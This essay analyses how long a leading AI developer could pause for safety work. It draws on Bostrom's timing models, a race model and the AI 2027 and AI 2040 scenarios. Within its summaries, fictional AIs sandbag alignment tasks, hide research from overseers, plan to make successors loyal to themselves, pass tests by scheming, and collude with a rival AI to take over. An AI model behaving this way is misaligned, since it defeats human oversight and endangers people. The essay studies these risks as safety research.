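Here p is the risk from launching immediately, h₀ is the current yearly death rate of 1/40, and h₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400. The rate of safety progress, k, equals −ln(1 − g) if safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table applies the formula to example values.

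| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk left after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 20% or 50%, as at the start |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 15 months | 20 months | 1.0% |

The wait is longest when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If safety work hardly reduces the risk, waiting gains too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If it reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. Whenever some waiting is worthwhile, the risk left at launch depends on the speed of safety work, not on the initial risk. A developer whose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year would launch at a risk of about 19%, and most people would not consider alignment finished at that level.

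That result depends on counting only the remaining lives of existing people. Bostrom mentions an earlier model that weighs the risk from superintelligence only against other dangers that build up while people wait. In that model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success falls to the yearly risk from those other dangers. With a starting risk of 20%, safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and an assumed background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's basic model. Planners who agree on every fact about alignment could therefore differ by decades on how long to wait if they disagree about how much future generations matter.

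Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said that other important factors would affect the best timeline. The advice is sound, because ordinary adjustments can change the answer a lot. In the same example, valuing each later year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to zero. Bostrom also considers people who would rather secure a normal lifespan than gamble on a very long one. Their aversion to risk generally lengthens the wait.

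The best-supported inputs in these models are the current death rate, taken from population statistics; the later death rate, taken from the mortality of healthy young adults; and the usual degree of risk aversion, taken from studies in health economics. The starting risk and the speed of safety work, which matter most for an AI developer, are assumptions. Nobody knows the right starting risk, so Bostrom tries values from 1% to 99%.

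### When the months are most useful

Bostrom's more detailed model is closer to the plan of stopping and using up a lead. He separates the years before anyone could deploy human-level AI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He assumes that safety work goes fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. This very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. Safety work would then go at roughly its pre-pause speed for several years before becoming very slow.

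When early gains are large, the best pause is often months or a few years. Reaching the capability sooner to start the pause sooner can even be worthwhile, because time spent with the real system removes more risk than the same time spent before it exists. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment.

Suppose, for example, that the risk is 20% when the developer pauses, and that safety work removes it at a yearly rate of 90% for three months, 50% for the following year and 10% after that. Bostrom's basic rule puts the best launch time at 15 months, when the risk has fallen to about 5.6%. A developer with a usable lead of only three months would get the risk down to 11%, and one with six months would get it down to 9.5%. The first three months remove more risk than the following twelve. If progress follows this pattern,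 even a short lead is valuable, and a developer whose lead is too short for the best pause should still pause for as long as it can.

But Bostrom assumes this pattern without deriving it from evidence. Kokotajlo's point about hidden failures suggests a less favourable one. Researchers might fix the visible problems in the first few months but make little progress on finding out whether the AI is scheming, so the measured risk would fall much faster than the real risk. A developer would then be most tempted to resume just when its results had become weak evidence about the remaining danger.

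Bostrom partly allows for uncertainty by adding safety tests. The developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is, and considers seven starting risks from 1% to 99% equally likely. It runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but a very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly. The developer then does better by launching early if the tests go well, and working longer if they don't, than by fixing a launch date in advance. If the system wasn't very dangerous to begin with, the developer usually launches within a year or two.

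A developer with a limited lead therefore can't fully know how many months it needs until it starts testing. A plan that fits within six months if the first tests go well might need two years if they go badly. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests more often than a safe one. But a scheming AI, which the tests are meant to detect, could recognise them and pass nearly all of them, and the developer would then launch early.

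### How a rival limits the choice

Bostrom's planner can wait as long as waiting is worthwhile, but a company with a rival may have to stop waiting sooner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which safety slows teams down. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI first.

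Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. A team that is behind can still win by choosing less safety than the leader, as long as the difference is larger than the leader's margin. Whether it wants to depends on how much it would mind losing, which the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, it is just as happy if the leader succeeds. At 1, it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. The most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to cut corners and overtake it is

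safety = margin/enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the same margin allows a safety level of 0.6. The follower could still win by lowering its own safety level to just below 0.3, but its chance of a safe victory would then be just under 30%. Because it values the leader's success half as much as its own, a 60% chance that the leader succeeds is at least as good for it, so it has no reason to overtake.

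The margin in this model is an abstract difference in capability, so nobody can convert it directly into months. Each team also chooses its safety level once, whereas a real developer learns during a pause and could resume if the rival came too close. Still, under this relation, the room a leader has for safety depends on how far behind the rival is and also on how the rival would respond, which the lead formula leaves out. A leader can therefore gain room by making its success less threatening to others, for instance by credibly promising to share the benefits.

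In his 2026 paper, Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends once a competitor catches up. If the case for more precautions is very clear, that competitor might also agree to halt, perhaps with some encouragement from the government, which would give the leader more time than its original lead. The pause would still end eventually as more developers reached the same level. Bostrom judges that the current leader is a small number of months ahead, which in the worked example is enough only with very fast AIs and little unaccelerated work.

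## AI 2027: a scenario in which the leader slows down and succeeds

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a leading developer might slow down, align its AIs and still reach superintelligence first. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company, until October 2027 and then splits into two endings. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence six months later, although its closest rival was only two months behind when OpenBrain slowed down. OpenBrain gains the extra time mostly by taking over other US companies' computing power.

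### The lead before the slowdown

In late 2025, the other US developers are 3–9 months behind OpenBrain. China's AI companies gradually merge into one state-backed project, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

In AI 2027, DeepCent is still moving more slowly than OpenBrain, though. It has 10% of the world's AI computing power, against OpenBrain's 20%. Its AIs make progress on algorithms 10 times faster than humans would alone, while OpenBrain's make it 25 times faster. These multipliers apply to progress, not labour. Even a short gap represents a lot of research, since in two months at its August pace, DeepCent makes as much progress on algorithms as human researchers would in 20 months.

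### The evidence and the vote

By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and thinks roughly 50 times faster. Agent-4 reasons in long strings of numbers instead of English, so people can't read its thoughts. An older model, Agent-3, monitors it and finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Tools that look for particular thoughts inside Agent-4 also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover, some of it during unrelated work.

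Neither sign is conclusive, because AIs often behave oddly for harmless reasons and the tools raise many false alarms. The safety team wants to freeze Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because they could lose their lead to China.

In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee that includes officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the other ending, two members vote the other way and the committee decides 6–4 to continue.

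### Four models in six months

OpenBrain then builds four models, each of which helps with the next.

| Model | Date | Can people read its reasoning? | Is it aligned? | What OpenBrain uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | By November 2027 | Yes | No | Supervised research and experiments on training |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Yes | Developing and overseeing Safer-3 |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | No, but Safer-2 can | The researchers accept the safety case | Designing Safer-4 and giving advice |
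| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | Yes in the story, but the researchers can't be sure | Building still more capable AIs |

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory its copies share, so they have to communicate in English. It also adds several dozen outside alignment researchers to the roughly ten already on the project, which multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers isolate versions of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another.

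The contradictions show that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to understand a model's thoughts from its internal workings. Agent-4 hid this discovery because it planned to use it to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's leaders accept that they have enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

The enlarged team explores dozens of approaches and puts the most resources into models that think in English, without training those thoughts to look good. It spends October building Safer-1 this way from an older model, with some help from Agent-4. Safer-1 makes AI research progress 20 times faster than humans alone would, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because most of its training rewards the same things as before, but people would notice serious plotting in its written reasoning.

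In November and December, the researchers use Safer-1 as a test-bed. They train models in different ways, read the models' reasoning to see which intended principles the models have learned, and try again. Hundreds more alignment researchers join during the last month of this work. By January they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest several techniques for the new training method. Developers could make it harder for a model to tell that it is in training, have AIs debate one another so that honest answers do better, and devote 40% of the computing power used for training to alignment instead of 1%. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this list incomplete, and it includes no reason why these techniques would succeed after earlier ones had failed. The whole plan depends on the new training method, because Safer-2 has to be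 trustworthy before it can check anything that people can't.

Safer-3 arrives in February and is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. It uses a more advanced design, closer to Agent-4's, so people can no longer read its reasoning and have to rely on Safer-2 to read it for them. The researchers find the safety case good enough to let Safer-3 design its successor. By April, Safer-4 is far more intelligent than the best people in every field, and nearly a million copies work on AI research at 40 times human speed.

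The human researchers disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned. The tests look good, but AIs wrote most of them and most of the safety case. Some researchers consider the work unfinished and beg for more time. OpenBrain continues anyway, ending the six months, because its leaders think DeepCent is too close behind for them to wait.

### What the timetable takes for granted

OpenBrain has a readable model about one month after the vote, an aligned one after three months and an aligned superintelligence after six. It loses its lead over DeepCent by December, before it has an aligned model. A developer that had to stop then would have only Safer-1, which is useful for research but still misaligned.

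OpenBrain loses less than six months of progress in the slowdown because it keeps improving its models throughout. It reaches superintelligence about four months later than in the race ending, where it does so in December 2027. In 2026, Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated that the total delay needed was more than a year, so the slowdown ending is much quicker than he now thinks likely.

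AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need "many years" to do the alignment work without AIs. In the scenario, AIs do most of the thinking and all of the programming, while people read the results and argue about what to trust. If "many years" means ten, AIs make the work go 20 times faster.

The two months between Safer-1 and Safer-2 are harder to explain. If alignment research speeds up as much as AI research in general, to 20 times human speed, two months equal a little over three years of human work. If it speeds up only 5 times, they equal ten months, a short time to solve a problem nobody had solved. If Greenblatt is right that safety research will speed up less than AI research, this part of the timetable would be much tighter.

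The training runs also have to be short, because the team trains many misaligned models before it gets Safer-2. If each attempt took two weeks and researchers needed the result before starting the next, they could make only about four attempts in two months. With enough computing power they could run more at once, but they would still need time to read the results. OpenBrain's timetable works only if AI speeds up nearly all of the research.

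### How OpenBrain avoids being overtaken

In November, the US President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-best US companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for concessions, including places in the new project. They accept token payments and don't sue.

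As a result, the other US companies can no longer overtake OpenBrain while it works on safety, and OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. AI 2027 predicts that this advantage will matter more than it did in the past, when clever human researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, because by late 2027 AIs do all the AI research in both countries.

The United States also attacks DeepCent's computer systems. The attacks, and the precautions DeepCent takes against them, slow it by about 25% in December and 40% in February. OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability in December, but OpenBrain is ahead again by February. Its AI research is then going 200 times faster than humans could manage, compared with 150 times at DeepCent.

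DeepCent's leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind. They choose a quick alignment method that doesn't work. China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. The two governments can't agree on anything in December, and no war follows.

In February, Safer-3 tells the President that one option is a deal with China, which would give both countries more time. It also thinks that working more cautiously could reduce the risk of losing control of later AIs. The President chooses to try to beat China. The countries make peace only in July, after the two superintelligences negotiate their own treaty, which gives the misaligned Chinese AI a share of the resources in space.

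OpenBrain starts with something like Greenblatt's Plan C, using up its own lead, and within about a month needs government help closer to Plan B. The story therefore only weakly supports the idea that a company could do all this alone with a two-month lead. Without the extra chips and the attacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain would probably have fallen behind before it could build Safer-3.

### The race ending

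If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick changes that remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own interests, and by mid-2028 officials almost always follow Agent-5's advice. Agent-5 later makes a secret deal with China's misaligned AI, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030.

Agent-4 also has to solve an alignment problem, to make its successor loyal to it. It begins with little more knowledge of how AI goals work than people have, but it has 300,000 superhuman researchers and succeeds by November. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently think that enough capable AI researchers could align a successor within weeks. People in the slowdown ending need longer mainly because they first have to obtain AIs that work for them. The two-month argument avoids this difficulty by starting with trustworthy AIs.

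### How much has to go right

Max Harms of MIRI found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which presents his own views, he praised the scenario as a whole but considered the race ending its only realistic path. He thought the slowdown ending was valuable as an exercise in hope, as long as readers understood it as one.

Success in this scenario depends on many things going well. Someone has to notice what Agent-4 is doing, although AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would. The committee has to act on uncertain evidence. Safer-1 has to be readable and still useful, and the researchers have to find a training method that works within about two months. Rival companies have to give up their projects, and China must neither pull ahead nor go to war. Safer-4 has to be aligned even though the researchers can't confirm it, and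 the people who control it have to use their power reasonably well.

If there were eight such turns, each with an independent 80% chance, all eight would happen only about 17% of the time. That figure overstates the difficulty in one way, since OpenBrain might recover from a setback or succeed by some other route. A longer lead would make only some of these turns more likely. It would give researchers more time to develop the training method and check Safer-4, but it wouldn't make the committee take the evidence seriously.

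Harms also objected to giving OpenBrain a clear lead. He described the main US developers in 2025 as "largely within spitting distance of each other" and called it very wrong to put the others three or more months behind. Knowledge spreads between developers when researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal some of what remains secret. He expected rivals to be less than two months behind in January 2027, and thought China might be level or ahead by August.

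If Harms is right, OpenBrain could lose its lead to another US company within weeks of slowing down, perhaps before finishing Safer-1. Pooling US computing power could still solve that problem, but the government would have to act faster. Harms considers some form of nationalisation plausible, but he expects that it would take time and that employees' loyalty to their companies would get in the way, whereas in the scenario the main changes happen within about a month.

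AI 2027 acknowledges that its technical assumptions are optimistic. Its authors wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to remain in control from the same starting point. They chose the result in advance, so OpenBrain's success isn't evidence that a developer in its position would probably succeed. The slowdown ending is more useful as an account of what success might require.

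AI 2027 is a forecast, its authors say, and "is not a recommendation or exhortation". They think slowing down is better than racing but don't endorse many of OpenBrain's other choices. They think Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and would like both companies to write out what they expect to happen. The authors published their own plan later, in AI 2040.

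### Whether readable models could be capable enough

OpenBrain can return to readable reasoning only if models that think in English can do advanced research. Words carry much less information than the strings of numbers inside a model, so a model that must write out its thoughts may be at a disadvantage on long problems. Developers could try to compensate with larger models and more training, but they might run out of suitable training data before the models are capable enough. Estimates of that limit depend heavily on extrapolating from current models and methods, so they are weak evidence about what developers will be able to build.

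If readable models can't get that far, OpenBrain has a much harder choice. It could keep Agent-4's design and try to align a model whose thoughts nobody can read, or stay with a weaker model and progress more slowly. It could also look for a design that is both readable and capable, but that would be a separate research project, and OpenBrain has only two months before DeepCent catches up.

AI 2027 also considers a more favourable case, in which the first AIs to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English. People would then find it much easier to notice misalignment, and the developer wouldn't have to spend a month rebuilding a less capable model. When the scenario was published, its authors knew of no leading company that had replaced written reasoning with strings of numbers in its best models, but they expected this to become worthwhile by April 2027.

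Developers could still lose this advantage by training models against their written reasoning, as Anthropic did by accident. A company that may want to follow OpenBrain's path therefore has to keep its models' reasoning honest well before it slows down.

### The scenario's pace against events

AI progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. Quantitative measures advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). At that rate, the 30 months from April 2025 to the committee's vote would become about 46, moving the vote to early 2029. The authors had called 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were already later when they published the scenario.

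The size of the shortfall is uncertain, partly because nobody can measure well how much AI speeds up research. In a discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated the speedup for early 2025. It hadn't yet seen a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The speedup grew during 2025, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumed, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

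The grading covers only the period before the events that matter here, so it can't show whether a developer could build something like Safer-2 in three months or whether a government would pool the country's computing power.

Slower progress wouldn't automatically give the leader enough time either. If everything moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, DeepCent would be about three months behind instead of two, but OpenBrain would need about nine months instead of six. The slower pace would mainly help with work that people do at their own speed, such as reading experiment reports and checking safety cases.

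## AI 2040: a plan for a lead of one to twelve months

AI 2040 recommends that the United States and China slow down together, but it also sketches what could happen without an agreement. Under Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the leader slows down on its own and spends its lead on safety work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would still be racing China. It would add some regulations and guardrails, but these could delay it by only a few months because it wouldn't be willing to let China win.

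thezvi describes Plan C as roughly the AI 2027 scenario with a bit more awareness. In one respect it is harder than the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where US attacks on DeepCent gave OpenBrain extra time. Plan C includes no sabotage.

The most detailed account of Plan C is the draft alignment roadmap that Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen, his co-author on AI 2040. They recommend how a company should use its limited time, but expect real companies to act much less reasonably.

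### A responsible leader with a rival close behind

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is in the lead. Its leaders would make large sacrifices to reduce takeover risk, such as slowing down for several months. But they lean towards continuing development, and would accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

AI 2040 also assumes that a rival, American or foreign, will overtake the leading company within 1–12 months if that company stops. Greenblatt (2025) gave the leader two to nine months, so the newer plan has to work for a wider range of leads. A company with a one-month lead has almost no time to pause, while one with a year could fit in several rounds of training and testing.

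The same plan could suit a US government that regulates its companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. The companies would then slow down together, so the relevant lead would be their lead over China. A company only a month ahead of its nearest American rival might have much more time under such rules.

### The four phases

| Phase | When it starts | When it ends | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
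| Preparation | It has already started | AIs make AI R&D labour three times faster | Safety research on models too weak to pose major existential risks themselves |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI R&D labour is three times faster | The company stops raising general capabilities | Limiting the danger from AIs and getting useful safety research out of them |
| Pause | By default, at minimum handoff capability | Handoff | Making the AIs trustworthy and competent enough to take over |
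| After handoff | Handoff | No fixed date | AIs develop their successors and deal with rivals |

Preparation can also end when AIs can do virtually all of the job of a fairly senior research engineer working remotely in early 2025. Around that point, AIs may become capable enough to scheme and cause serious problems if nobody restrains them. They also become very useful for safety research, and the company begins to rely on them for it.

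The company still keeps pace with its rivals during mitigation and elicitation, so it doesn't use up its lead. This phase could produce more safety work than the pause. If it lasts a year and safety labour goes three times as fast as today, the company gets three years' worth of labour at today's speed. A three-month pause at ten times today's speed would add two and a half years' worth.

Greenblatt and Larsen based their priorities for this phase on a fairly typical scenario. In it, nobody has caught a company's main models scheming, although researchers have produced some models that scheme clumsily in unusual experiments. The models reason in a form that people can't read, and the tools for decoding it help only slightly. Restrictions on the models are basically working. These conditions are less convenient than the ones OpenBrain has after it returns to models that think in English.

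### Why stop at minimum handoff capability

A model can reach minimum handoff capability, the level at which aligned AIs could take over the work, while it is still misaligned. It can also still need training in particular skills, as long as that training doesn't raise its general abilities. Once it is aligned and has had that training, it must at least be able to automate both AI R&D and technical safety research.

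A company can't identify this level just by measuring how much AIs speed up AI R&D. Handoff may require difficult conceptual research, and AIs might be much worse at that than at programming. In that case, they could be speeding up AI R&D enormously by the time they are good enough at the conceptual work. This is one reason Larsen's range for the multiplier at this level is so wide, from 5 to 100.

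A company that pauses before minimum handoff capability has weaker AI researchers and can't hand over to them, however well it aligns them. Suppose a company is six months ahead and pauses for three months below that level. If it then moves at the same speed as its rival, it will have only three months of lead left when it reaches minimum handoff capability.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect human checking to be the slowest step by this level, so going further would probably add danger without much progress. The case for stopping there depends on the risk of takeover being fairly low on the way up, compared with the risk beyond it.

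They list several reasons to slow down sooner:

- The company may be unable to keep AIs at that level under control. Under Plan C, though, Greenblatt and Larsen would probably accept some of that risk.
- The company may have a large enough lead to pause more than once, though this is unlikely under Plan C.
- China's progress may depend mostly on stolen US models and algorithms. Slowing down would then slow China too, and cost the United States almost nothing.

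If China's progress does depend on theft, US companies could slow to the speed China would manage alone. They would get more time in total without ever stopping completely. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on US progress. But slowing down works only if all the leading US companies do it. If only the leader does, China can steal what it needs from the others, and they can overtake the leader too.

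A company might also have good reasons to train more capable AIs before handoff. Its research might be limited by the AIs' abilities, or it might have a method that reliably prevents scheming in stronger models but still have other preparations to finish. Some alternatives to handoff also need more capable AIs. Under Plan D, a safety team may have no choice, because the company keeps training stronger models whatever the team advises.

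Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to get both decisions wrong, probably by raising capabilities too fast and then handing off too late because they want to keep people involved. Humans will become too slow to follow what is happening, and the AIs will end up in charge without anyone having decided to put them there. Greenblatt and Larsen think a company would do better to measure how close it is to handoff and then hand over deliberately, if that is better than its other options.

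### What the AIs work on during the pause

Most of the work during the pause goes into building tests the company can trust. With such tests, alignment would become much more like ordinary machine learning: researchers would find a failure, change the training, and test again. Until the AIs pass, the company has to monitor them and limit what they can do.

Scheming is the biggest problem for the tests, because a scheming AI would try to pass them. So researchers mostly have to study substitutes and hope the results also apply to real schemers. They could study AIs that start scheming during training, perhaps under conditions chosen to make this more likely. They could also train a model to act as a schemer might, but its behaviour might be too artificial for them to learn much from it.

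Other substitutes don't scheme but resemble schemers in some way. For example, one experiment used a model that expressed conservative political views only when it was confident that the user was conservative, so its behavior, like a schemer's, depended on whom it thought it was dealing with. Researchers can test whether a training method removes this kind of hidden pattern, and they could create many different models of this kind. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that about half the value of this research will come from natural schemers, a third from these looser analogies, and a sixth from models trained to act like schemers.

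Tests can mislead even when an AI isn't scheming. The AI may notice that it is being tested, learn to look good instead of doing the task well, or change as it keeps learning on the job. An outside adversary could have given it a hidden loyalty during training. The company can reduce some of these problems by holding back tests that differ from the ones it trained on and checking whether the AI still does well on them.

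Researchers also need to test the judgement the AIs will use after handoff. They could give a model only what people knew in 2005 and see whether it suggests strategies for AI that look sensible in hindsight. They could also ask it to rediscover unpublished safety research, or to tell scheming models from ordinary ones. These tests take time to design, and Greenblatt and Larsen think building good ones could be most of the difficulty.

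Each round of testing may include a training run and time for people to study the results, so a company could find a promising method and still run out of time to improve it.

A worse possibility is that the tests don't work and nobody notices. If researchers know that a method is failing or too slow, they can switch to methods they have strong reasons to trust without repeated testing. Greenblatt and Larsen consider readable reasoning the most promising of these, provided that a model limited to it can't scheme unnoticed and is still capable enough. OpenBrain starts with this approach in AI 2027, whereas in the roadmap it is mainly a fallback.

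### What must be true before handoff

The company needs evidence that its AIs aren't scheming and that they can do every task that would otherwise hold up the work after handoff. Of these tasks, Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about open-ended research in safety and philosophy. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agreed that making AIs competent enough at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default. The author wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully.

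Greenblatt and Larsen are unsure exactly what values or motives the AIs should have. Their best guess is that the AIs should be corrigible. Corrigible AIs generally follow human instructions given through the proper channel, such as a political institution, and don't resist correction or oversight. This goal is more realistic for a short pause because it is narrower than giving AIs a complete set of human values. But corrigible AIs can still do great harm if the people instructing them have bad aims.

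The lead that the company keeps for its AIs has to last until rivals no longer threaten to build misaligned superintelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways to reach that point. The AIs could find an alignment method with so little overhead that rivals adopt it, stay ahead of all rivals, help bring in regulations that restrain them, or stop rival projects by sabotage.

The reserve lasts longer if safety work adds less time to development. Suppose the AIs have a one-month lead at handoff and, without safety work, would develop new models as fast as their rival. The rival catches up in five months if safety work adds 25% to the time each step takes, and in two months if it doubles that time. If a company used its whole lead before handoff, its AIs would have to skip safety work or fall behind.

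The company therefore has to keep deciding whether to pause for another month. If the next month would lower the chance of a bad handoff by five percentage points but raise the chance of disaster through a rival by three, the company should keep pausing. If the month after that would lower the first risk by two points but raise the second by six, it should hand off before that month starts. The company should pause longer if it sees signs of scheming, and for less time if a rival is catching up fast. Real companies won't have such precise numbers, and they could see signs of scheming while a rival is catching up.

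If the AIs need a reserve of one month, as Redwood Research guesses, a company with a one-month lead couldn't pause at all. In the earlier example with 2 unaccelerated months, the company needed a lead of 5 to 16 months, depending on which of the multipliers Larsen considers likely was used. A twelve-month lead, the longest that Plan C covers, would be enough in much of that range, but a three-month lead would be too short in all of it.

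### If the months are not enough

The company should try to gain more time well before the pause. Its AIs could develop ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement, or help the government stop advanced AI from spreading. They could also demonstrate what AI can do, so that governments take the danger more seriously. If this succeeded, the company could move from Plan C to something closer to Plan A or B.

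AIs might not become very useful for military, cyber or surveillance work until they are well past the capability level at which mitigation and elicitation start. A company may therefore have to get much of the way to minimum handoff capability before its AIs can do much to extend its lead.

Catching an AI scheming could also persuade governments to act. Greenblatt and Larsen advise keeping records that outsiders can check, because rival companies and countries might suspect that the company staged the incident. Even good evidence might not be enough, so they want the company to prepare for having to keep using its AIs even if it repeatedly catches them misbehaving.

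Another option, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation", is to let the rival overtake. The company would stop raising capabilities, put all its resources into safety, and give its methods to whoever eventually carries out a handoff. Giving up something valuable would show governments and competitors that the company was serious. The company would also no longer have to finish its research before the rival caught up, though its methods would still have to be ready before the rival needed them.

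The rival might not use the methods, but Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a company would be biased toward this objection because it conveniently justifies staying in front. They think it quite plausible that stepping aside will look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight. They still think a company is unlikely to do it, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

The company could also try whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated people could think at AI speeds and do the work that humans don't trust AIs to do. The roadmap includes a very low-confidence guess that this would take 3–5 years after fairly powerful AIs exist, which is three to five times the longest lead in Plan C. The guess assumes an enormous effort that might cost trillions of dollars and need government powers to speed it up. Greenblatt and Larsen call emulation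 almost hopeless under Plan C and very hard even under Plan B.

For some of these exits, the company might keep raising capabilities beyond the level needed for handoff, stopping at the highest level where it could still control the AIs with reasonable effort. Greenblatt and Larsen expect this limit to be above the level needed for handoff, but they aren't sure. If it is below, the company would lose reliable control of its AIs before they were capable enough for handoff.

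### How much confidence the authors have in Plan C

Greenblatt and Larsen call misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of their plan. They don't think the resources available under Plan C are enough for a high degree of safety. The company would sometimes go ahead despite a substantial risk because waiting while a rival caught up looked even riskier, and it might never learn much about how large the risk was.

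This sounds more pessimistic than Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of about 45% takeover risk for Plan D, in which a company does less for safety than in Plan C. The statements don't necessarily conflict, since takeover could be the most likely of several outcomes even with a probability below 50%. The roadmap gives advice on using a lead of up to twelve months, which its authors think is probably too short.

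AI 2040 describes Plan C as better than an all-out race but still a bad plan, in large part because it leaves too little time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that rules mild enough to preserve the lead over China can only be "nibbling on problems at the edges to some extent".

More time for technical work would leave other dangers in place. If a few companies or officials control the first superintelligence, they could gain enormous power even if it obeys them perfectly. Kokotajlo also worries that a sudden shift in the balance of power could lead to a world war. In AI 2040's short versions of Plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate but fail to reach a deal because the United States won't let China verify that it is complying. China then has to trust that the United States is being careful as it approaches superintelligence.

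### Why Plan A takes about a decade

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the least bad plan it currently knows of. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of AI 2040 but speaks only for himself, describes the timetable in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China raise capabilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s with AIs at about the level of top human geniuses. Billions of these AIs then work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres. Alexander mentions about ten years of this work, but the scenario's dates leave only about five before the AIs take over some government functions in 2040. Five years is still five times the longest lead in Plan C, which is twelve months.

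The AIs also have far more time after handoff than under Plan C, where they might have a month before a rival caught up. Alexander says that if they wanted until 2100 to be sure they had solved everything, people should give them that time.

A much longer delay before handoff could cause other problems. The agreement might collapse, as arms control deals have. The New START nuclear treaty expired in 2026 after Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine. A country might also have hidden some of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Secret projects will also become harder to detect as training gets cheaper. The decade-long delay therefore depends at least as much on how long a deal could last as on how long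 alignment takes.

The number of chips could grow during the delay by more than the tenfold or hundredfold that Kokotajlo warns of. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the world's AI computing power growing about 100 times between roughly 2030 and 2033, and another 100 times by 2040. If the deal failed just before it was due to end, rivals could restart the race with around 10,000 times the computing power they had when they stopped, unless both countries destroyed their newer data centres.

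The AI Futures Project isn't certain that a decade is best. In replies to readers, it said that Plan S, a complete shutdown, might be better than Plan A. One reader preferred restricting the supply of computing power while letting research on algorithms continue. He thought this could often gain 15–30 years.

### Ngo's objection to the scenario's framing

Richard Ngo, who helped critique and improve Plan A before its publication, criticised it in *Selective Optimism*, which thezvi summarises. Ngo thinks the scenario makes it hard to tell what its authors recommend from what they included for realism. He calls Plan A an optimistic forecast. He would have left out all the dates, because readers will focus on 2040 and miss the more valuable details. He would also like a slower handoff and less emphasis on a race with China, since he expects other disruptions to matter too.

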